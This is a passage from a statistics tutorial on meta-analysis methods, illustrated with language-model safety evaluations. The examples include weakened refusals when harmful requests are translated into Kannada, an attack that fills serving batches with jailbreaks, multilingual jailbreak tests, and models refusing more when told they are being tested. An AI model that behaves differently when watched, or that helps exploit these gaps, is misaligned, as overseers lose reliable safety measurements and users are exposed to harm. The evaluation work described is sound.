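If a model fails in only one of the conditions, its odds ratio is zero or infinite, and methods that start from each model's log odds ratio have to add a small constant, typically 1/2, to the counts. The Mantel–Haenszel formula needs no such adjustment, as metafor notes, because the model still contributes to one of the two sums. The formula gives a usable estimate except in extreme cases, such as when no model ever fails.

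### The same assumption in a regression

Many researchers would analyse the Kannada data with a logistic regression instead, which predicts the log odds of refusal from the model and the language:

log odds of refusal = *α* (one value for each model) + *β* × (1 for Kannada, 0 for English).

The models can have different starting rates, but they share one *β*, so the odds ratio for language is the same for all of them. Fitted to the four tables, this main-effects regression gives an odds ratio of 0.86, almost the same as the Mantel–Haenszel estimate. The two are close because the Mantel–Haenszel estimate is a one-step approximation to the regression's odds ratio, according to proofs cited by Rice and colleagues. They also cite a proof that the Mantel–Haenszel test is identical to a standard test in a closely related regression. To let the effect of language differ between models, the researcher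 has to add an interaction term, which in effect gives each model its own *β*.

The pooled and separate regressions by Garg and colleagues have main effects only, though they do allow for repeated use of the same prompts:

| Odds ratio of refusal | All models | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannada against English, harmful requests | 0.97 | 5.31 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
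| Telugu against English, harmful requests | 0.90 | 3.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Announced test against plain cue, harmful requests | 2.85 | 2.63 | 3.45 | 2.69 | 2.35 |
| Kannada against English, harmless requests | 8.69 | 19.15 | 3.75 | 4.61 | 5.34 |

The pooled figure describes every model in the third row reasonably well, but none in the first. In the fourth row, all the models moved in the same direction, but by such different amounts that 8.69 is a poor guide to any one of them. All four pooled figures come from the same kind of regression, and the pooled output gives no way to tell the good summary from the bad ones. The interval for Kannada, 0.79 to 1.20, looks like a precise measurement of almost no effect.

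Telugu shows the same cancellation as Kannada. Across five Indian languages and four models, Garg and colleagues found ten differences from English on harmful requests that were significant after correcting for multiple tests. Three were increases, all in Gemma, and seven were decreases, all in the two Qwen models. A reader who copies the 0.97 into a literature review may well omit the researchers' note about opposite effects.

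Fitting one regression per model solves only part of the problem, because each regression still averages over the five cues. Qwen2.5-72B refused less often in Kannada than in English under the plain cue (65.8% against 75.9%) but slightly more often when told about the test (88.4% against 84.4%), although the second gap is small enough to be chance. The model's odds ratio of 0.64 describes neither situation well, and the plain cue most resembles ordinary use.

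### A direct use: refusals in shared batches

Direct uses of the Mantel–Haenszel estimate in language-model safety seem to be rare. One is in Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026), which studies batching. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, which slightly changes the order of the arithmetic and occasionally changes the output. The lab investigated whether an attacker could weaken a model's refusals for other users by filling the batches with jailbreaks.

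Three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, each answered 468 safety-related prompts alone and then again in batches with seven other requests. Those requests were harmless, jailbreaks, a mixture, or requests that models normally refuse. With jailbreaks in the batch, the three models gave the safe response to 307, 356 and 368 prompts, compared with 307, 361 and 372 alone. The pooled odds ratio for alone against batched was 1.03, with a reported interval from 0.91 to 1.16. Applying the formula above to the published counts gives the same estimate but a wider interval, from about 0.87 to 1.23.

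The lab did not run a Breslow–Day test and relied on the observation that no model moved in the opposite direction. The counts support this, with odds ratios of 1.00, 1.06 and 1.05 for the three models. Chance alone would usually spread them much further apart. So the effects do not cancel between models here, and the pooled estimate of 1.03 is a fair summary of the three tables.

The tables ignore the pairing, though. Only ten of the 1,404 responses switched between the two conditions, and nine of those went from safe to unsafe. With each prompt as a stratum, the Mantel–Haenszel estimate is 9/1 = 9. The exact interval is very wide, from about 1.2 to nearly 400, and the net change is only about half a percentage point, but a split this uneven would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.02). The other three kinds of batch gave 8 switches to unsafe and 1 to safe, 11 and 1, and 8 and 3, so the content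 of the batch made little difference. The lab had retracted an earlier version of the report because it called the result a clean null without mentioning this pattern.

Nine switches are limited evidence. The lab added the test of direction after seeing the data, and only the result for mixed batches remains significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. The lab also classified the responses by matching text patterns. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines this experiment with three related ones. In one of these, a reviewer read 63 apparent switches and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. If the same proportion held here, about three of the ten switches would be real.

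The near-zero pooled effect is not strong evidence of safety. The lab could confirm that requests had shared a batch as intended in only 22.1% of the cases it checked. If sharing a batch with jailbreaks lowered refusals by 10 points, and the other requests were unaffected, the measured drop would be about 2.2 points, but the experiment could reliably detect only drops of 4.7 points or more.

The direction may also depend on which models are tested. In another experiment, Kadadekar varied the batch size across 15 models, and 159 responses switched towards refusal while 81 switched away from it. The share of safety responses that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Kadadekar therefore attributes the direction to the set of models tested, not to batching, and recommends testing the exact model and server settings that a company plans to use.

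### The estimate as a weighted average

Rice and colleagues argue that many textbooks are wrong to advise against pooling in this way unless the effects are equal. The arithmetic never requires equal effects. If they differ, the Mantel–Haenszel method and similar ones still estimate a weighted average of the strata's true effects. Rice and colleagues say that checking whether effects are equal to decide whether the method is valid is "without foundation". In their talk *A re-appraisal of fixed effect(s) meta-analysis*, Rice, Higgins and Lumley suggest asking instead which question an analysis answers.

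*A Note on the Mantel-Haenszel Estimators* (2016) proves that the Mantel–Haenszel risk difference and ratio of rates also converge to weighted averages as the sample grows. In simulations based on a study of the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, the estimates stayed close to the average effect across all patients, even when the drug helped one subgroup and harmed the other. Rice and Hansen reanalysed the rosiglitazone heart attack data with an exact method that does not assume equal odds ratios and got an odds ratio of 1.43 (interval 1.01 to 2.00), very close to the original result. They conclude that the original analysis was fine as an estimate of the average odds ratio in those trials.

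So 0.87 is a valid estimate of a weighted average, but Rice and colleagues are clear that such an average may not be useful to anyone. In their example, several small trials suggested that magnesium helps treat heart attacks, but two very large ones, with 58,050 and 6,213 patients, found no benefit. The pooled result is useful only if the combined patients resemble the population that doctors care about.

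The Kannada estimate does badly by that standard, because its weights depend on how often each model refused, not on how many people use it. Defending the estimate would require finding a population in which Qwen3-32B counts almost six times as much as Gemma, and there is no reason to think that one exists. The risk difference is easier to interpret. Its Mantel–Haenszel weights are equal here, so the result is the familiar −2.6 points for an equal mixture of the four models, although such a mixture is unrealistic.

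Averaging also assumes that Gemma's additional refusals make up for Qwen3-32B's additional failures, which is false when a person who wants harmful help can choose between the models. Gemma is the most permissive of the four in English, where it refused 71.9% of the requests, and Qwen3-32B is the most permissive in Kannada, where it refused 63.8%. Translating requests into Kannada therefore lowers the refusal rate that person faces by about 8 points, regardless of Gemma's improvement. For a company that runs only Gemma, which refuses more in Kannada, harmful requests in that language are less of a worry than unnecessary refusals.

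The weighted average is a sensible answer to some safety questions. A researcher screening dozens of system prompts might want to know which ones raise refusals on average, and then study those in detail. Rice and colleagues describe geneticists using pooled effects this way to choose which findings to try to replicate. Screening for harm is different, because a change that makes one model much less safe is worth finding whatever it does to the others. When any nonzero effect matters, Rice and colleagues suggest testing the strong null, that every effect is zero. If the average itself is of no interest, they suggest testing whether the effects are equal. On the Kannada data, both tests overwhelmingly reject their null hypotheses, while the test of the average gives *p* = 0.21.

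## Measuring heterogeneity: Q, tau² and I²

The Breslow–Day test shows that the four models do not share one odds ratio for Kannada, but it does not measure how far apart their true effects are. Medical reviewers call that spread heterogeneity and usually describe it with Cochran's Q, tau² and I². Q measures the evidence that the effects differ, tau² estimates how much they differ, and I² compares real differences with noise. Readers often mistake I² for a measure of how much the effects differ.

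### Inverse-variance weights and Q

Q, tau² and I² all start from the precision-weighted average introduced earlier. Each model has an effect *yᵢ*, its log odds ratio, and a weight *wᵢ*, equal to 1 divided by the effect's variance (its squared standard error). Deeks and colleagues note that these weights make the pooled effect as precise as possible.

| Model | Log odds ratio | Variance | Weight | Distance from pooled effect | Contribution to Q |
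|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +1.64 | 0.102 | 9.8 | +1.87 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.88 | 0.054 | 18.4 | −0.65 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.49 | 0.050 | 20.1 | −0.27 | 1.4 |
| Sarvam-M | −0.29 | 0.064 | 15.7 | −0.06 | 0.1 |

The weights add up to 64.0, and the weighted average is −0.223, an odds ratio of 0.80. Its standard error is 1/√64.0 = 0.125, which gives an interval from 0.63 to 1.02.

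Q adds up the squared distances from this average, *ȳ*, with the same weights:

Q = Σ*wᵢ*(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)².

If all the models had the same true effect, Q would average 3, which is its degrees of freedom (df), the number of models minus one. The four contributions add up to 43.6, and chance alone would produce a value that large about twice in a billion tries. The Breslow–Day statistic for the same data was 49.8, which is close because both statistics test the same hypothesis. Software packages differ slightly in how they compute Q. StatsDirect's *Mantel-Haenszel Test and Odds Ratio Meta-analysis* measures the distances from the Mantel–Haenszel estimate instead, which would give 44.0 here.

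Kulinskaya, Hoaglin and Bakbergenuly point out in *Exploring Consequences of Simulation Design for Apparent Performance of Methods of Meta-analysis* that inverse-variance weighting treats the variances as known, although they come from the same counts as the effects. With odds ratios, chance variation that makes an effect look larger can therefore also reduce its weight, which can bias the pooled effect. If Gemma had failed to refuse 10 Kannada requests instead of 14, its odds ratio would have risen from 5.2 to 7.4, but its weight would have fallen from 9.8 to 7.7.

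### Tau²

Tau² is the variance of the true effects. The simplest way to estimate it, which DerSimonian and Laird published in 1986, starts from the average value of Q. When the true effects vary, Q averages

df + tau² × (Σ*wᵢ* − Σ*wᵢ*²/Σ*wᵢ*).

Setting this equal to the observed Q and solving for tau² gives

tau² = (Q − df) / (Σ*wᵢ* − Σ*wᵢ*²/Σ*wᵢ*).

For the four models, tau² is (43.6 − 3)/(64.0 − 16.9) = 0.86. If Q is smaller than df, the formula gives a negative number, and the convention is to report zero.

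Tau, the square root of the variance of the log odds ratios, is easier to interpret than the variance itself. Here tau is 0.93, and since *e*^0.93 is about 2.5, a model one standard deviation above the average has an odds ratio 2.5 times the average one. Suppose Kannada had no effect on average, and a model refused 78% of requests in English, the average for these four models. If its own effect were one tau below or above zero, it would refuse 58% or 90% of requests in Kannada. If the true effects were normally distributed with this tau, half of all pairs of models would have odds ratios that differed by a factor of more than 2.4.

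The same formulas work for risk differences, where Q is 54.4, tau is 17 percentage points and the pooled effect is −0.4 points. A reader who saw tau next to the pooled effect would be unlikely to conclude that language makes no difference.

### I²

I² is the share of Q that exceeds what chance would produce on average:

I² = (Q − df)/Q = (43.6 − 3)/43.6 = 93%.

Again, the convention is to replace negative values with zero. I² estimates the share of the observed variation between the models' effects that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. In Kannada, that share is about 93%.

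Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, give an equivalent definition that makes the comparison with noise explicit:

I² = tau²/(tau² + *s*²),

where *s*² is a "typical" sampling variance for one stratum. For these tables *s*² is 0.064, so I² is 0.86/(0.86 + 0.064), which is 93% again.

In another comparison from the same study, the pooled effect is a good summary. In Kannada, telling the four models that they were being tested raised the odds of refusal in each, with odds ratios of 3.7, 4.6, 4.0 and 2.4. Q is 2.9, slightly less than its df of 3, so tau² and I² are both zero. The pooled odds ratio of 3.6 reasonably describes the effect on each model.

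### Direction does not affect any of the three

All three measures depend on how far apart the effects are, not on which side of zero they fall. Adding 2.0 to every log odds ratio in the first table, while keeping the standard errors the same, would not change Q, tau² or I².

| | Odds ratios as measured | After adding 2.0 to each logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.17 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.42 | 3.1 |
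| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.61 | 4.5 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.75 | 5.6 |
| Pooled | 0.80 | 5.9 |
| Q | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Tau² | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| I² | 93% | 93% |

In the right-hand column, Kannada makes every model refuse much more often. A developer could safely conclude that translation does not weaken refusals in these four models, although the size of the improvement varies. In the left-hand column, Kannada weakens refusals in at least two of them. An I² of 93% can occur in both cases, so it cannot show that effects have cancelled. Detecting cancellation requires looking at the individual effects or using a test designed to find effects in opposite directions.

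I² also does not depend on the scale of the differences. Higgins and López-López point out that it stays the same if every estimate and its interval are scaled by a common factor. Halving all four log odds ratios and their standard errors would leave I² at 93% but reduce tau² to a quarter of its value. This is why they call I² a measure of inconsistency, meaning how poorly the confidence intervals overlap, and reserve "heterogeneity" for the spread of the effects.

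### More prompts raise I²

If every count in the four tables were a tenth as large, each model would have answered about 20 prompts in each language, with the same refusal rates. Every weight would also be a tenth as large, so Q would fall by the same factor, to 4.4. With 3 degrees of freedom that is not significant (*p* = 0.22), and I² would drop to 31%. Gemma's odds ratio would still be 5.17 and Qwen3-32B's 0.42, but a reader who relied on I² would see little reason for concern.

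This calculation somewhat exaggerates the effect. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, warn against changing the sample size while keeping the estimates fixed, because a study of a different size would produce different estimates. With 20 prompts, sampling error would usually push the four odds ratios further apart than they are here. A fairer comparison keeps the true effects fixed and changes only *s*² in the formula tau²/(tau² + *s*²), where *s*² is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

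| Prompts in each language | I² if tau is 0.93 | I² if tau is 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 3% |
| 199 | 93% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 99% |

The estimated tau for Kannada is 0.93. A tau of 0.13 would be minor for most purposes, since a shift of one tau would move a model's refusal rate from 78% to about 75% or 80%. Yet with 10,000 prompts, a tau of 0.13 produces the same I² of 93% that the Kannada data produce with 199 prompts. The large automated test sets now common in AI evaluation therefore make a high I² almost inevitable, unless the models respond nearly identically.

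Rücker and colleagues showed the same thing with 70 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. The original trials had an I² of 18.6% and a tau² of 0.018. They then simulated trials with 64 times the precision and the same underlying variation. I² rose to 96.0%, while tau² came out at 0.028, a change they attribute to chance. In real meta-analyses, they also found that, at a given tau, doubling the typical trial size was associated with an I² about 6 percentage points higher.

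A better analysis of the same data can change I². If the correlation that Garg and colleagues estimated held here, a paired analysis would raise Q from 44 to about 73 and I² from 93% to 96%, but tau² would fall only from 0.86 to 0.84.

I² can also be zero when the effects probably differ. For harmless requests under the plain cue, the odds ratio for Kannada against English was about 17 for Gemma and between 4.6 and 4.8 for the other models. But Gemma refused only two harmless requests in English, which makes its odds ratio very imprecise. Q is therefore only 2.5, and I² and tau² are zero. The regressions on all five cues, which use far more responses, show a similar gap between Gemma and the other models.

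### The case for I² and against it

Julian Higgins and Simon Thompson proposed I² in 2002 because the existing measures were hard to compare between meta-analyses. Q grows with the number of studies, so a Q of 40 is overwhelming evidence of heterogeneity among four models but about what chance alone would produce among 40. Tau² depends on the scale of the effect measure, so a tau² for log odds ratios isn't comparable with one for test scores. I² avoids both problems. *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses*, which they published with Jonathan Deeks and Douglas Altman in 2003, argues that I² measures consistency better than the usual test for heterogeneity, which often misses real differences among a few small studies and can detect trivial ones among many.

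The 2003 paper became one of the most cited of the century, and I² spread far beyond medicine. Its critics mostly accept the formula but object to how people interpret it. *Basics of meta-analysis*, by Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues, gives the example of a treatment with an average effect of 50 points. Doctors want to know whether the effect ranges from 40 to 60 across populations or from 10 to 90. I² does not provide this range, though many people believe it does. Higgins was also an author of the original proposal for I².

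Rücker and colleagues argue that the decision to pool should depend on whether the differences matter in practice, and that tau² is the right measure for this. They suggest setting a limit in advance. For example, a reviewer might decide that odds ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25 are too different to combine, which corresponds to a tau of 0.22 and a tau² of 0.05. The Kannada tau² is about 17 times that. An AI developer could set such a limit in percentage points before running a test, and it would mean the same thing however many prompts the test contained.

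I² is still useful for checking whether the differences in a chart of effects in ten models are mostly noise. A low value would be a reason not to rank the models by how they responded to Kannada. Tau is the relevant number for judging how much it matters which model a company deploys.

### Thresholds

Much of the misuse of I² comes from fixed cut-offs. The 2003 paper "tentatively" called values of 25%, 50% and 75% low, moderate and high. Higgins and López-López explain that these labels were meant only for randomised trials. They also say the earliest benchmarks, from 2002, came from an informal argument about when the test for heterogeneity becomes significant with 10 to 30 studies, and were not based directly on the size of the differences between effects.

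The current guidance from Deeks and colleagues, also meant for randomised trials, replaces the cut-offs with four overlapping ranges. Heterogeneity may be unimportant when I² is below 40%, moderate between 30% and 60%, and substantial between 50% and 90%. They call it considerable from 75% upwards.

They warn that such thresholds can mislead, and that the importance of a value also depends on the size and direction of the effects and the strength of the evidence for heterogeneity. They require reviewers to consider heterogeneity, particularly when effects differ in direction, and note that an average may then mislead. *From Five-Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a review of recent methods, concludes that there is no theoretical justification for using a cut-off such as 50% to classify heterogeneity or choose a model.

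Typical I² values vary greatly between fields. Higgins and López-López cite a reanalysis of 9,895 medical meta-analyses in which the median I² for log odds ratios was 22%. In 134 meta-analyses of prevalence, which combine single rates from surveys that are often very large, the median was 96.9%. The Kannada result is extreme compared with the medical meta-analyses but ordinary compared with the prevalence ones. A study that pooled the models' refusal rates without comparing two conditions would resemble the prevalence studies and would probably have a very high I².

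Cut-offs also give researchers an incentive to exclude results that raise I². Without Gemma, the Kannada data have an I² of 36% and a pooled odds ratio of 0.57, so translation appears to weaken refusals fairly consistently. Deeks and colleagues call it generally unwise to exclude studies because of their results, though they recommend analysing the data with and without an outlier. Excluding Gemma would hide the one model that became much more cautious.

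### Four models are very few

With few strata, both I² and tau² are very uncertain. *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses* reports that I² has low power when there are few studies and that its intervals can be wide. *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals* warns that I² may be particularly unreliable with fewer than about ten trials. Meta-analyses this small are common in medicine. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites surveys in which the median meta-analysis had seven, six or three studies.

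Some of the error in I² is systematic, because I² cannot go below zero. If a change had exactly the same effect on four models, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and I² would average 14% rather than zero and exceed 50% about one time in nine. A measured I² of 50% is therefore weak evidence for or against real differences between models. By the method described next, its 95% interval runs from 0% to about 85% with four models, and from 0% to about 76% with ten.

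One common method for calculating the interval assumes that the true effects differ by fixed amounts, so that Q follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. The lower limit is the amount of difference at which the observed Q would be unusually high, and the upper limit is the amount at which it would be unusually low. For Kannada, the resulting interval for I² is 87% to 96%.

The Q-profile method gives a confidence interval for tau². It adds each possible value of tau² to every model's variance, recomputes the weights, and recalculates Q. The interval contains every tau² for which the recalculated Q is plausible, which for four models means between 0.22 and 9.35. For Kannada, the interval runs from 0.32 to 17.5. On the odds ratio scale, one tau could be a factor of anywhere from 1.8 to 66, so the effects vary a good deal, but the data put almost no useful upper limit on how much. Deeks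 and colleagues advise that this interval is likely to be informative only with five or more studies.

Converting those limits into I² gives 83% to 99.6%, which is wider than the first interval, partly because the two intervals have different estimands. Higgins and López-López explain that the noncentral distribution applies when the true effects are fixed, so the narrower interval is about these four models. The Q-profile method treats the four as draws from a wider population, so its interval has to allow for the chance that another four would have been quite different.

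The choice of estimator also affects the results. Higgins and López-López calculated I² in several ways for 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine and got values from 47.4% to 94.2%. Simulations favour other estimators of tau² over DerSimonian and Laird's, and Cochrane's review software now uses one of these, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), by default. REML gives a tau² of 1.15 for Kannada, compared with 0.86. According to Cochrane's *Issue 5 February 2026 newsletter* (2026), the software has also used a new calculation of I², based on tau², since January 2025. I² therefore now depends on the estimator, and with REML the Kannada value would be 95%. A report should name the estimator it used.

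### Heterogeneity in published AI studies

Some meta-analyses of AI results report these measures. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled experiments on how persuasive language models are using REML, and assessed heterogeneity with tau², I² and Q before looking for explanations in subgroups.

Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, pooled 195 accuracy figures from 20 studies of programs that classify the sentiment of tweets. Q was 518,042, whereas sampling error alone would give about 194, so sampling error accounted for almost none of the variation. I² was therefore near 100%, but with large test sets it would have been nearly as high even if the accuracies had been much more alike. The estimated variances are more useful. Converted back to percentages, they imply that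 accuracies one standard deviation below and above the 80% average are about 65% and 91%, a large difference in practice.

Other analyses allow for differences between models without measuring how much the effect varies. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a multilingual safety test of models that can use tools, includes a regression on 174,928 observations from 27 models. The regression gives each model its own baseline "to absorb between-model heterogeneity", which allows for different starting rates but not different effects. Replacing the ethical prompt with a neutral one multiplied the odds of a violation by 11.47 (interval 6.54 to 20.10), and this single ratio applies to every model, as the shared *β* did in the Kannada example. The interval accounts for the clustering of observations within models, but it measures uncertainty about the shared ratio, not the range of effects across models.

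A reader can sometimes estimate heterogeneity from published results. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models' stated intentions predicted their behaviour. With inverse-variance weights, the pooled correlation was +0.25 (interval +0.22 to +0.28). Yet the correlation was +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku (interval +0.70 to +0.79) and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Sonnet's correlation was estimated about as precisely as Haiku's, these two models alone would contribute more than 400 to Q, when chance would produce about 10 for all 11 models together. I² would then be above 97%. Kocielnik and colleagues do show the results by model and discuss the two models with negative correlations.

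## Random-effects models, prediction intervals and whether AI models are a sample

Researchers who find a large tau² often switch to a random-effects model, which drops the assumption that Kannada has the same effect on every AI model. It treats the true effects in the four tested models as draws from a distribution of effects across AI models in general, and estimates the mean and spread. The opposite effects still cancel in the mean. The spread is more useful because it lets researchers forecast the effect in an untested model, but the forecast is only as reliable as the assumption that the tested models are a sample from that distribution.

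### The weights and the mean

The measured effect in model *i* differs from the mean of the distribution for two reasons. Its true effect differs from the mean, with variance tau², and sampling error adds a further variance *vᵢ*. Weighting by precision, as before, gives

*wᵢ* = 1/(*vᵢ* + tau²).

The DerSimonian-Laird method gives a tau² of 0.86 for the Kannada log odds ratios. The sampling variances are at most 0.10, so every weight depends mostly on tau².

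| Model | Log odds ratio | *vᵢ* | *vᵢ* + tau² | Share of weight, common-effect | Share of weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +1.64 | 0.102 | 0.965 | 15% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.88 | 0.054 | 0.918 | 29% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.49 | 0.050 | 0.913 | 31% | 25% |
| Sarvam-M | −0.29 | 0.064 | 0.927 | 24% | 25% |

The weighted average log odds ratio is −0.02, which is an odds ratio of 0.98. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights, or 0.48, so the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.38 to 2.5. The common-effect odds ratio was 0.80, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.02. The random-effects estimate is closer to 1 mainly because it gives Gemma about the same weight as each of the other models.

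A test of whether the mean differs from zero gives *p* = 0.96, even though Q gave overwhelming evidence that the effects differ from each other. The wide interval shows that the mean is uncertain, but not that the models moved in opposite directions.

### The prediction interval

A company about to release an untested model in Kannada needs the likely range for a single model. The usual prediction interval combines the spread of the true effects with the uncertainty about their mean:

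mean ± *t* × √(tau² + SE²).

SE is the standard error of the mean, and *t* is a multiplier that replaces the usual 1.96 because tau² is an estimate. For Kannada, the calculation is −0.02 ± 3.18 × √(0.86 + 0.23), which gives odds ratios from 0.035 to 27. A new model that refused 78% of harmful requests in English could refuse anywhere from 11% to 99% in Kannada.

The multiplier of 3.18 comes from a *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of models. Q has the same degrees of freedom, because estimating the mean uses up one. Another common convention subtracts two, because both the mean and tau² are estimated from the four effects. This raises the multiplier to 4.30, and the interval then runs from 0.011 to 88. Both conventions are approximations, and the choice would hardly matter with 40 models, but a report on four should state its convention.

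*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of the distribution of true effects on average over repeated sampling. A single interval can cover much more or much less.

The prediction interval can also show whether the pooled estimate is a good summary. For the effect of announcing a test in Kannada, the pooled odds ratio was 3.6, tau² was zero, and the prediction interval runs from 2.2 to 5.8, so a reader would expect a new model to become more cautious too. This interval is probably too narrow, because four models are too few to establish that tau² is zero.

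A prediction interval that includes 1 does not prove that effects go in both directions. Without Gemma, the three remaining models all have odds ratios below 1, yet their prediction interval runs from 0.20 to 1.6. The interval extends above 1 because three models are too few to predict a fourth model's effect precisely.

### The Hartung–Knapp correction

The ordinary interval for the mean, 0.38 to 2.5, treats tau² as known. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, note that this may be inappropriate, especially with few studies, and that several alternatives have done better in some situations. One of these is the Hartung–Knapp correction. *Study specific prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* describes how it rescales the variance of the mean and uses a *t*-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of studies minus one.

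The scaling factor compares the observed scatter of the effects with the scatter that the model expects:

Σ*wᵢ*(*yᵢ* − mean)² / (*k* − 1),

where *k* is the number of models. For Kannada this is 3.98/3 = 1.33, which raises the standard error from 0.48 to 0.56. The larger change comes from replacing 1.96 with 3.18. The corrected interval for the mean odds ratio runs from 0.17 to 5.7.

The correction can also shrink the standard error, because its factor falls below 1 when four effects happen to agree closely. The factor is a harmless 0.96 for the effect of announcing a test in Kannada, but chance agreement could bring it near zero. Some statisticians therefore never let it go below 1.

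### Testing more models, not more prompts

The intervals are so wide because the study has only four models, rather than because it has only 199 prompts. The next table varies the size of the study while holding the mean and tau² at their estimated values.

| Study | Prediction interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 4 models, 199 prompts | 0.035 to 27 |
| 4 models, unlimited prompts | 0.036 to 27 |
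| 20 models, 199 prompts | 0.13 to 7.2 |
| Unlimited models | 0.16 to 6.0 |

Unlimited prompts per model would barely narrow the prediction interval, while 16 more models would bring it close to its minimum width. That minimum is still wide because it reflects real differences between models. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore test more models with fewer prompts each if the goal is to forecast new models, and fewer models with more prompts each if the goal is to learn about a particular one.

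Leaving Gemma out shows roughly how such forecasts can fail. A researcher who had tested only the other three models would have predicted an odds ratio between 0.20 and 1.6 for a fourth, but Gemma's is 5.2. Subtracting two degrees of freedom instead of one would have widened the interval to between 0.03 and 13, which includes Gemma but is too wide to be useful. This is a hard test because Gemma is the most extreme of the four, but safety evaluations exist partly to find extreme models.

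### The argument for generalising

Applying these intervals to untested models requires three premises:

- The tested models stand for a wider population that includes the new model.
- Their effects are exchangeable, which means that nothing known beforehand gives a reason to expect a different effect in one model than in another.
- Their effects and measurement errors are independent, apart from what they share through the mean.

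The arithmetic runs just as smoothly when all three are false.

#### A wider population

Researchers do not choose AI models at random. Because of limited resources, Garg and colleagues tested only open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. Those models are unlikely to represent the large closed models behind the most popular chatbots. Other researchers choose models because they are famous. Developers of famous models may put more work into multilingual safety training. If so, results from those models would make other models look safer than they are.

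The population of AI models also changes every few months. A prediction interval estimated from 2025 models might apply to another variant of one of those models but not to the next generation.

Medical reviewers rarely have a random sample of studies either. A common defence of random-effects models is that they require only exchangeable effects, not literal random sampling.

#### Exchangeable effects

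In the Kannada test, exchangeability was doubtful before anyone saw the results, because Sarvam-M's special training for Indian languages was a good reason to expect a smaller language gap.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger counterexample. The researchers sent jailbreak prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. Most were least safe in a language other than English, but 22 were least safe in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. So for every developer except Anthropic, knowing the developer is enough to tell whether a configuration was least safe in English.

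A single normal distribution fits such clusters poorly. The pooled results also depend on how many configurations each developer contributes. English was the least safe language overall, probably because Grok supplied a quarter of the configurations and failed more often than the others. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test with another set of prompts and 53 configurations. Again 22 were least safe in English, but eight of the Grok configurations had left that group and eight GPT configurations had joined it, so even the pattern by developer may not carry over to new prompts.

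#### Independent models

The 61 configurations came from only 16 base models, most of which Zhang and colleagues ran at several randomness settings. Of the 61, 36% were least safe in English. If all the configurations were independent, the margin of error on that share would be 12 percentage points. If configurations from the same developer always behaved alike, the effective sample size would be five, one for each developer, and the same formula would give a margin of 42 points. To account for this dependence, Zhang and colleagues also fitted their statistical model to the 16 base models alone.

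A simple formula shows how much information related models contribute to an equal average. If the true effects of two models from the same developer have correlation *r*, and there are *m* such pairs among *k* models, the average is as precise as one from

*k*² / (*k* + 2*mr*)

independent models. The Kannada test has one such pair, the two Qwen models. If they always responded alike, the four models would be worth 2.7 independent ones. Larger panels can lose more. *Lumen-bench* tested 30 models from nine providers, but eight were from Alibaba and seven from OpenAI. With a correlation of 0.5 within each provider, those 30 would be worth about 10, and with a correlation of 1 about 6.

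The Kannada mean is sensitive to whether the two Qwen models are counted separately or as one family, and neither choice is clearly right. Merging them before pooling raises the average odds ratio from 0.98 to 1.22 and gives a prediction interval for a new family of 0.006 to about 260.

#### Independent errors

The four models' measurement errors are not independent, because the models are tested on the same prompts. A poor translation, for example, can shift all four effects in the same direction. A request that is hard to refuse in both languages adds little error, because its difficulty mostly cancels when the languages are compared.

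This premise is plainly false, but that matters least for the Kannada effect. If the sampling errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the random-effects mean would rise only from 0.48 to about 0.52, because the real differences between models are much larger than the sampling errors. Shared prompts matter more when models agree. For the effect of announcing a test, where tau² is zero, the same correlation would raise the standard error from 0.15 to about 0.24.

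No formula corrects for an error shared by every response. Garg and colleagues verified the Hindi and Bengali cues but not the Kannada ones, which they drafted with the help of machine translation. If an awkward sentence in the Kannada cues made models more or less likely to refuse, it affected every Kannada response, and adding models would not reveal the problem.

### The fixed-effects view

The alternative is to make claims only about the tested AI models. Statisticians who take this view call it "fixed effects", in the plural, to distinguish it from the common-effect model, which assumes a single shared effect. Each AI model has its own true effect, which the researcher estimates separately, and any average covers only those effects.

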